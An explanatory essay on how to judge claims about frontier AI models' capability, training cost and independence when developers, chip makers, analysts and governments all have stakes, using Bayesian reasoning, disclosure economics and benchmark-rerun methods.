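# Verifying claims about frontier AI models when every source has a stake

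## Claims about AI models and the parties who make them

AI companies make public claims about what their models can do, what they cost to build and how much they rely on others' technology. Customers use these claims to choose suppliers, investors use them to price shares, and governments use them to write export rules. Most readers cannot check the claims, and many of the people who could have a financial or policy interest in the answer. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released models in January 2025 that it described as cheap to build, investors around the world sold technology stocks, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. To judge whether those investors were right, readers need to know exactly what DeepSeek claimed, who disputed it and why, and which records would settle the matter.

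### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write prose, answer questions and produce code, among other tasks. The best-known American examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai make competing models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

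A model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Training a model "from scratch" means starting with random weights rather than those of an existing model. The developer feeds in a vast body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly each time the model predicts badly. This stage, called pre-training, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips.

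A developer can shorten part of this work by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, said the practice is routine inside the big companies, and that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Distillation gives the student's developer the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it cannot copy a model wholesale, and the developer still has to do the rest of the training. But it can require few examples. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones.

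Developers and outsiders compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, is a set of graduate-level science questions. The score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and token budget the tester runs it with (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the questions or answers are in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the score comes out too high. Some testers therefore keep their questions from developers, which makes the test a held-out test.

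Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented chips. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, where they send in questions and see answers. This difference matters a great deal for checking test scores but less for checking how a model was made, because developers who publish weights usually still withhold the training data and the records of the training run. Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders mostly lack what developers know about the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests.

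### Capability, cost and independence

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, usually a test score or a comparison with another model. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 model would support a headline such as "Chinese model draws level with America's best", which nobody can check because it names neither the test nor the American model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, ran the tests itself in April 2026, and its results can be stated in a checkable form. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 90% of GPQA-Diamond correctly, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a held-out test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% and 78% on the same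 two tests, so the size of the gap depends on both the test and the American model chosen. CAISI's combined estimate put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's chosen tests implied about two.

Cost claims go wrong mainly in which costs they include. The $294,000 in the CTV News headline covers only the training, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, that turned an existing DeepSeek model into the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek had already spent about $6 million on that base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. Even together, the two sums leave out research, abandoned experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an example of the work such figures omit. For one step of post-training, the open model's developers tried four settings side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The paper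 reports elapsed time instead of the usual single dollar figure because that figure hides this kind of work. A checkable version of the R1 headline would say that DeepSeek spent the equivalent of $294,000 on the final training of R1, not counting the base model or earlier research.

"Cheap" can also refer to the cost of training a model, the price per token, or the total cost of completing a task. Developers pay for training, and Li (2026) reported in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost roughly one-tenth as much to train as their overseas rivals. Customers pay the price per token, which a developer may set below cost to win business. The total cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both could solve, and found that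 V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

An independence claim states that a developer made a model without another developer's weights, without another model's answers, or without foreign or restricted chips. It means little unless the speaker specifies which. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chip makers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training, which is much harder. The claim that can be checked is therefore that engineers refined a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, which leaves open what hardware was used for pre-training. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, described how other Chinese developers have begun to experiment with moving earlier phases onto domestic chips, so claims about their models also need to name the phase.

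Besides chips, a model can also depend on other models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Even if they had done all of this on Chinese chips, the resulting model would still have depended on an American one.

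### Who speaks, and what each stands to gain

An interested source is a person or organization that gains or loses depending on whether others believe a claim. Nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of frontier models is an interested source.

Developers want customers and capital. According to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), about 750,000 words of output in July 2026 cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A good deal of corporate spending therefore depends on whether the cheaper model can do the same job. If buyers believe it can, DeepSeek gains and OpenAI and Anthropic lose. Those two have a lot to lose, since investors valued each at nearly $1 trillion, according to *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026).

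Developers also make claims about one another, often to lawmakers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records that Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face favour open weights. Several of these positions suit the company's business. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, Hugging Face hosts open ones, and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accuse Chinese firms of distilling their models. The accusation may be accurate, but it is also a request for protection and a signal to buyers that the accusers' models are worth copying.

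Chip makers have a stake mainly in the independence claims. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the chips behind R1 before American export restrictions took effect. That statement protects Nvidia as much as it protects DeepSeek. Huawei gains whenever a well-regarded model runs on its Ascend chips. A Huawei specialist appeared at a MiniMax event in December 2026 to explain how closely the two companies' products work together.

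Analysts sell their judgements, and striking judgements sell better than dull ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis called the $6 million headline about DeepSeek's base model wrong, and its *DeepSeek Debates* put the company's hardware spending well above $500 million. The same article rated DeepSeek the best open-weight developer in the world, so simple hostility does not explain the estimate. Investors also pay for views on how much hardware the industry will need. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived doubts about Silicon Valley's heavy spending, but Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) found that analysts still expected demand for compute to rise.

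Evaluators need access to the models they test. Toner told the senators that companies share information about the pace of AI progress when and how it suits them. She suggested auditors who work inside a company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. Such auditors would see more than outsiders but could disclose less, and they would have reason to stay on good terms with the company. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test V4, because it could download the model's weights and run them on rented chips. But CAISI has a different stake, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation in July 2026. CAISI did fix its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which removes one of the easier ways to bias a comparison.

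Governments use claims about models to defend or attack export controls on chips. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, AsiaOne reported. The official's explanation is convenient for Washington, since a gap narrowed by copying is weak evidence that the chip controls failed. China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Less than two months earlier, the ministry had itself alleged that many American firms had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). Researchers outside government also draw policy lessons from company figures. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats the small number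 of chip-hours that DeepSeek reported as evidence that export controls cannot fully stop a country from building near-frontier models, though it acknowledges that some people doubt the number.

The same party can want people to believe opposite things. At the December event, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Yan also announced a 55-fold rise in M4's efficiency over two months. Looking constrained helps a company argue for more chips or more patience, while looking ingenious helps it win customers. An American developer may likewise want investors to see a secure lead and lawmakers to see a threatened one. Officials who defend export controls can cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls work, or a narrow gap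 as evidence that the country needs stricter ones. A reader therefore needs to know the audience as well as the speaker to tell which way a statement is slanted.

### Lies, selective truth and what a stake proves

In disputes about AI models, lying is probably less common than selective truth, in which every figure is accurate but the choice of figures misleads. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published score for V4. A reader who checked that number would have found it accurate but learned nothing about the tests that DeepSeek's report left out.

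Selection can also happen when others repeat a claim. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company stated that the $5.576 million training cost covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Many who repeated the figure left out the exclusions. It would be unfair to call that a false claim by DeepSeek, though the company did emphasise how economical the training was and had good reason to welcome the headlines.

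A source's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but not evidence that it is false. A developer with a cheap and capable model would advertise it just as eagerly as one who was exaggerating. Interested sources also hold most of the records. DeepSeek knows how long its chips ran and Nvidia knows when it shipped them, so a reader who dismissed everything either company said would have very little left to work with. The same rule applies to accusers and the accused. Anthropic has an interest in showing that rivals copied its models, and DeepSeek has an interest in denying it, but neither interest makes the company's claim untrue.

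The evidence worth looking for depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What the statement must name | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model version, benchmark, harness and the model it is compared with | A rerun of the same test by someone else, preferably alongside a held-out test |
| Cost | The training stages and expenses it counts, and the price assumed for chip time | Chip-hours that fit the model's size and training data, backed by rental, purchase and payroll records |
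| Independence from another developer's weights | The suspected parent model | A direct comparison of the two sets of weights, or records of training from a random start |
| Independence from another model's answers | The suspected teacher model and the training stage | The training data itself, or the teacher's usage logs; similar answers are weaker evidence |
| Independence from foreign or restricted chips | The type of chip and the training stage | Shipping and purchase records, logs of the training run, or inspection of the data centre |

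## What a statement from an interested source is worth

How much a reader can learn from an interested source's statement depends on how much more likely the source would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had made one, readers learn almost nothing from the announcement.

### Updating on a claim the speaker wants believed

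Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The rule is:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if the claim is false)

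The likelihood ratio is the probability that a source would make a statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the claim that a new model matches a named rival at programming, and the model's developer then announces that it does. The reader thinks the developer would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, since the developer can choose among tests. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds from about 0.43 to 0.68 and the probability to about 40%.

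Now suppose the rival company concedes the point instead. This is an admission against interest, a statement that harms the speaker if people believe it. The rival might concede the point 30% of the time if it were true and only 2% of the time if it were false. The concession is therefore 15 times as likely if the point is true, which raises the reader's belief to about 87%.

| What the reader observes | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief, starting from 30% |
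|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the claim | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| The developer does not make it | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| The rival concedes it | 30% | 2% | 87% |
| The rival does not concede it | 70% | 98% | 23% |

The second row follows from the first. If nearly every developer with a good model boasts about it, the lack of a boast is strong evidence that a model isn't good, even though a boast is only weak evidence that it is.

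These percentages are invented, and in practice a reader has to guess them. The most important guess is how often the source would make the claim if it were false. If the developer would do so only 10% of the time, the same announcement raises belief to 80%. Publishing a model's weights can make a false claim less likely, because anyone can then rerun the test and expose a false score. Outsiders can't check training costs as easily, so a developer risks less by understating them.

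An admission is credible only to the extent that it hurts the speaker. For instance, the low rating that MiniMax's founder gave his own model also supported a case for more chips. An American developer who tells lawmakers that Chinese rivals have caught up may lose some customers but gain protection. If the developer would say this 60% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, a reader who thought it 30% likely to be true should raise that estimate to only about 39%.

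### What selection adds to a score

Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* gives everyday examples of selective truth-telling, such as an academic who would never invent results but may choose which ones to publish, and a lobbyist who may keep quiet about an unfavorable analysis.

A developer can inflate a test score by running the test several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose it runs a test ten times, changing the prompt slightly each time, and the scores scatter around a true value of 70 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2 points. If the runs are independent, equally noisy and normally distributed, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 3 points, too high. The developer can then publish a score of 73 that it really did obtain. The average of all ten runs would usually fall within a point of 70, so an equally good rival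 that published its average would look about three points worse.

Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. Choosing the better of two scores adds about 0.6 standard deviations, and choosing the best of a hundred adds about 2.5. The inflation is smaller when the runs share some of their noise. If half the variance is common to all ten runs, choosing the best adds about 1.1 standard deviations.

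A reader who knows there were ten runs can subtract the three points. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a similar situation, in which a salesman has several facts about his product but the buyer can absorb only a few, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. This protects the buyer, but only because he knows how many facts the salesman started with. Milgrom pointed out that this number could instead be uncertain and impossible to verify, but did not analyse that case. Readers of a launch announcement are usually in that position, because they rarely know how many prompts, settings and benchmarks the developer tried.

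### When silence is bad news

Milgrom showed that a seller does best to reveal everything he knows if the buyer can take it all in and can tell when something is being held back. In his proof, a seller can always disclose everything and get the price that the facts justify, so no seller will accept less. Buyers who understand the seller's motives will not, on average, pay more than the goods are worth. Every seller therefore gets exactly the price that the facts justify, and gains nothing by hiding them.

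Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same result and illustrated it with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about it. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller gives no number, the buyer should expect an empty box. The argument holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again.

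A developer's vague claim about its model can indicate a weaker result than the wording suggests. If a developer describes its model as "among the leading models", the model probably did not come first, since the developer would have said so if it had.

The result depends on several conditions that often fail. The seller must know the facts, and the buyer must know that the seller knows them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study sources that may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Silence could then mean that a source has no evidence or that it is withholding some, and it looks worse the more likely the source was to have evidence.

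Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is good at some task. A test is equally likely to go well or badly. A good result would raise the reader's estimate to 80%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. The developer publishes good results and hides bad ones. If there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, silence should lower the estimate to 40%. If there is a 90% chance, silence should lower it to about 25%. A missing score is therefore much more suspicious on a benchmark that every developer runs than on an obscure one.

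Silence is also weak evidence of bad news when a source has another reason not to disclose. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a drinks maker whose ingredient list would reveal its recipe to competitors. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their training data private, whether or not it contains a rival's answers. Suppose that 98% of developers who had distilled a rival's model would withhold their data, and that 90% of the others would too. A reader who initially put the probability of distillation at 30% should raise it to only 32% on finding the data withheld.

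Finally, there must be some way to check what the seller discloses. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The patient cannot check this claim, partly because "best" has no definite meaning and partly because the detailed evidence might take years of medical training to follow.

Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A lawyer who charges $10,000 if he wins a case and $1,000 if he loses does not need to prove his skill beforehand, because a weak lawyer would lose money on those terms. A model developer could similarly promise customers a refund if the model fails an agreed set of tasks. If a developer refused to offer such terms, that would be weaker evidence about its model, because customers can also cause failures by using a model badly.

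### Claims that nobody can verify

Economists call a statement cheap talk when listeners cannot check it and the speaker faces no direct penalty for making it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In its model, a sender knows a number and a receiver acts on what the sender says about it. The sender wants the receiver to act as though the number were somewhat different from its true value. The sender cannot credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate. The receiver can learn only which of a few broad ranges the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

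Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT course, gives a formula for the ranges in a simple case where all values are equally likely and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the error. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and a developer wants readers to rate its model ten points too high. The most informative message it can credibly send is whether the model is above or below 30. Readers will guess 15 if they hear "below" and 65 if they hear "above". A developer whose model deserves exactly 30 would like readers to guess 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so it has no reason to prefer one message over the other. If the developer wants to exaggerate by only five points, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. If it wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, readers can learn nothing from what it says.

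Most sellers are less constrained than this because they want the highest possible rating regardless of the truth. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the receiver to say yes, no message can be informative. An unsupported claim that a model is the world's best therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one.

A buyer can still believe a seller about some things. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and earns the same from either. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can trust the recommendation, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. A customer can likewise reasonably trust a developer's advice on which of its own models is better at programming, if the developer earns the same from each.

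Most statements about AI models fall between proof and cheap talk. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this middle ground, where a source can lie but lying has a downside. A benchmark score for an open-weight model is close to proof, since an exposed lie would damage the developer's reputation. A claimed training cost is closer to cheap talk unless the developer also publishes figures that outsiders can check for consistency.

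### When rivals can be relied on to reveal the truth

Courts rely on opposing lawyers to bring out the facts, and readers of AI news might hope that competing companies will do the same. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when this works for verifiable evidence. A sophisticated listener who knows which facts matter and what each source wants may need only one source, for the reasons that Grossman and Milgrom gave. A naive or poorly informed listener may be misled even by several competing sources, but competition can make up for this if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, all the facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one source wants people to know it.

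The capability gap between Chinese and American models comes fairly close to meeting this condition. Suppose the true gap is eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4. American developers gain by producing better evidence if readers believe the gap is two months, and DeepSeek gains by doing so if they believe it is a year. Both sides can get the evidence because both can run the open-weight model.

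Competition is a much weaker check on claims about training cost. American developers would like to show that DeepSeek's figures are too low, but DeepSeek holds the payroll and the records of chip use, so its rivals can only offer estimates. Competition also fails as a check when all the sources benefit from the same mistake. DeepSeek and Anthropic both gain if customers overrate what frontier models can do for a business, so neither has much reason to correct them.

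Adding a second source can leave a listener worse informed, even when the two sources want opposite things. Kartik and colleagues show that the effect depends on whether disclosing or concealing evidence has a downside for the source. If neither does, a second source does not change what the first one reveals. If disclosing does, each source reveals less when the other reveals more. A source with moderately good evidence expects the other's disclosures to move the listener towards the truth anyway, so it has less reason to disclose its own. This loss can outweigh what the second source contributes.

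The effect reverses when sources are penalized for hiding information, and each then reveals more when the other does. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. This effect suggests that audits and penalties for hiding results would make competition between AI developers more informative. By contrast, disclosure itself can hurt a company that accuses another of distillation, because publishing its evidence may show future copiers how it detects them.

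### Many sources, one origin

Agreement between sources is strong evidence if they are independent. If five sources reach the same conclusion separately, each with the likelihood ratio of 1.6 from the self-serving claim above, their ratios multiply and raise a belief of 30% to about 81%. If four of them are repeating the fifth, the belief should rise only to 40%.

A second source adds support to a claim only if it would have said something else had the first source been wrong. CTV News, The Decoder and Scientific American all reported that DeepSeek spent $294,000 on training R1, but they all took the figure from DeepSeek. Their agreement is good evidence that DeepSeek said it, but it does not make the figure any more likely to be right.

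Sources can also be partly dependent. Two analysts may build separate cost estimates but assume the same price for an hour of chip time. If that price is wrong, it will push both estimates off in the same direction. Several leaderboards may use the same leaked test questions. Institutes with a common funder may work separately but all hesitate to publish something the funder would dislike. Agreement among such sources is stronger evidence than one source alone, but weaker than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

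Agreement between opponents deserves more weight, because each would normally object to a false statement that helped the other. Nvidia's statement about the chips behind R1 protects both Nvidia and DeepSeek, so agreement between them doesn't deserve this extra weight. Agreement between DeepSeek and a US agency that wants to show the export restrictions are working would be stronger evidence.

### Choosing between experts

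A reader who cannot follow the technical argument still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that such a reader can use: the arguments the experts make to each other, the number of other experts who agree with each one, the opinions of people who assess experts (including those who award credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

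Each kind of evidence has limits. A novice may not understand the arguments but can notice when one expert answers the other's objections and the other does not reply. Goldman recognised that a quick and confident debater can do well in such an exchange without being right. He also argued that agreement among many people is not always further evidence. A guru's thousand followers add none if they would believe him whether or not he was right.

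Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but can look at the sky on the day. Similarly, anyone can compare a developer's earlier launch scores with later independent tests, or check whether an analyst's forecasts of prices and release dates came true. A good record on one subject is weaker evidence about another. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, which is a reason to trust the next score DeepSeek publishes on a similar test, but only a weak reason to trust its account of where its training data came from.

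### How much sponsorship shifts results in medicine

Medical researchers have measured what happens when a company pays for the study of its own product. The most thorough summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

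In the review, sponsored studies reported favourable results for a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independent studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. The evidence on harmful side effects was inconclusive, because the review had only four papers on them and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

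On the usual quality checks, sponsored studies were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means hiding from participants who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks could not explain the bias. Companies can get favourable results from well-run studies by testing against a weak competitor, choosing a dose that suits their product or leaving bad results unpublished. The comparison is observational, so some of the difference might also arise because companies pay for studies of products they already expect to succeed.

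The lesson about quality checks also applies to AI. A developer can run a benchmark flawlessly but compare its model with an older rival model, or give its own model a better harness. Reading the results table before the summary is good practice in both fields.

The figure of 1.27 does not carry over to AI, and because it compares how often studies come out favourably, it cannot be used to correct an individual test score. AI developers usually write, run and publish their own tests, whereas drug companies have to deal with outside doctors, ethics committees and regulators who can demand the full data. That would tend to make the bias in AI larger. But outsiders can rerun many AI tests in hours for a modest sum, while a drug trial can take years to repeat, so exaggeration in AI is easier to catch. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

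### Is it a fallacy to discount by motive?

Whether a model scores 90% on a test does not depend on who benefits from the score, so discounting a reported score because of its source may seem ad hominem, an attack on the speaker instead of what the speaker said. That objection is right about arguments and evidence that a reader can examine directly. If Huawei published a mathematical proof, its interest in selling chips would not affect whether the proof was valid.

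Accepting testimony means relying on the speaker. When DeepSeek states how many hours its chips ran, outsiders have reason to believe the figure because DeepSeek knows the answer and would probably not misreport it. Anything that affects how likely it is to misreport is therefore relevant, including what it stands to gain. A motive to misreport raises the chance that DeepSeek would give that figure even if it were false, so its statement is weaker evidence.

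In this calculation, a motive to make a claim can lower the likelihood ratio towards one, but cannot by itself lower it below one. It is therefore a fallacy for a reader to lower their estimate from 30% to 20% because a developer praised its own model, unless the praise was fainter than a good model would have earned. It is also a mistake to keep discounting a claim for motive after checking it, because the developer's stake in a score hardly matters once an outsider has reproduced it.

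A better objection is that almost everyone in these disputes has a motive and nobody can measure how much each one matters, so a reader can discount unwelcome claims and call it caution. Bayes' rule does not remove this danger, because the reader chooses the percentages. It helps to write them down before hearing the claim, and to use the same ones for American and Chinese companies in the same position. A reader who thinks DeepSeek would publish a flattering score 60% of the time when it was undeserved should give OpenAI a lower figure only for a specific reason, such as a better track record or a stricter outside check.

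## Repeating the tests on open-weight models

Test scores for open-weight models are among the easiest claims to check, but rerunning the tests still takes care. A badly configured rerun gives low scores, which can look like proof that the original scores were exaggerated.

### The steps of a rerun

The tester first downloads the weights from the developer's official page and records the exact version. The download includes a chat template, which puts a conversation into the format used in training. Developers sometimes correct these templates after release, and a faulty one can ruin a model's results.

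The tester then loads the weights at the numerical precision the developer specifies, which may be 16, 8 or 4 bits per weight. Using fewer bits than the developer intended, called quantization, requires fewer chips but slightly changes the model's answers. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they would fill the memory of about twelve Nvidia H200 chips. CAISI ran the model on H200s and newer B200s in the cloud.

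The next step is to choose the settings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and other settings limit the length of an answer or exclude unlikely tokens. CAISI used the values DeepSeek recommended, along with its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) and maximum reasoning effort.

Before running new tests, the tester reproduces a score that the developer has published. CAISI used GPQA-Diamond for this. If its result had been ten points below the published score, the most likely explanation would have been a mistake in its own set-up. Matching the score doesn't rule out every mistake. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test that requires no tools, so it wouldn't reveal a fault in how the set-up handles them. But V4 also scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, where models use tools to repair real software, so CAISI's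 set-up probably had no serious fault in tool use.

The tester waits until then to run benchmarks the developer did not choose. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in all, including two held-out tests: PortBench and a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those its authors could have asked, so every score has a sampling error. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of that error) is:

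√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions. At a score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198), or about 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 94%. CAISI's scores of 90% for V4 Pro and 91% for Opus 4.6 differ by about two questions. Assuming the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a one-point lead is well within sampling error. A test would need roughly 7,000 questions for a one-point difference at this level to reach two standard errors.

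Comparing the models question by question reduces the noise, since both took the same test. Suppose V4 got six questions right that Opus missed, and Opus got eight right that V4 missed. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, still nearly twice the difference.

The error is smaller when a tester only wants to know whether a developer reported its score honestly. Both used the same questions, so if their set-ups match, their results should differ only because of randomness in the model's answers. Suppose a model always gets 170 of the 198 questions right and 10 wrong, and gets the other 18 right half the time. Its score will average about 90%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1.1 points. Averaging 16 runs cuts that to about 0.3 points. Testers usually average 8 to 32 runs on benchmarks like this one, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that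 runs its own tests of AI models.

Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with the published scores of eight models, each from a different developer, and found no statistically significant differences. DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for R1, and Epoch measured 71.7%. CAISI measured 72.6% for the same model on GPQA. The three results are so close that there is little reason to doubt DeepSeek's figure.

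However, Epoch's comparison could not reliably catch small exaggerations. Its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it would usually have missed the 3 points a developer could gain by publishing the best of ten runs. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch's. On average, the seven scores exceeded Epoch's by 1.1 points, which could be due to chance or mild selection.

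### Why honest reruns disagree

Careful testers can get different scores from the same weights, but the prompt usually matters little for current reasoning models on simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeating a single set-up produced about as much variation.

The harness matters more when a model has to take many steps using tools. Epoch found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-Bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The token limit also matters, because a model that runs out of tokens may never give its answer. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a proper test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, requires a limit above 32,000 tokens.

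Brand and Lambert criticised CAISI's evaluation of V4 for this reason. CAISI gave models a simple harness and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train them to work in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code. A common harness makes models easier to compare but can understate what each one can do. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. A developer that reports a higher score with its own harness may therefore be honest.

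Quantization usually has a small effect on benchmark scores. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 77.8% when compressed to 8 bits. But the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20% to 15% on a mathematics test, so a tester who checks only one benchmark can miss a real loss.

### How much hosts of the same model differ

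Few people can afford a dozen H200 GPUs, so most use a company that hosts the model. Epoch AI found that the choice of host caused more variation in scores than anything else. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy. When gpt-oss ran on Amazon's Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also did worse with newer models, which people most want tested.

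Some of these gaps are large. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* (Durner) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found gpt-oss-120b scored 6.3 points lower on GPQA-Diamond through Bedrock than through the best host, though later figures were higher. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) notes that the company also found surprising differences on a mathematics competition. Artificial Analysis averaged 32 runs per host on that test, so random variation should explain little of the difference.

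Moonshot AI has published the most detailed checks, in its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The company sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from its own service. The requests test tool calls, in which the model outputs an instruction to run a program such as a search engine. Moonshot measures whether the host's model calls tools for the same requests as its own model does, and whether each call follows the required format. The table gives some November 2025 results for one version of Kimi K2.

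| Host or software | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call tools | Tool calls made | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
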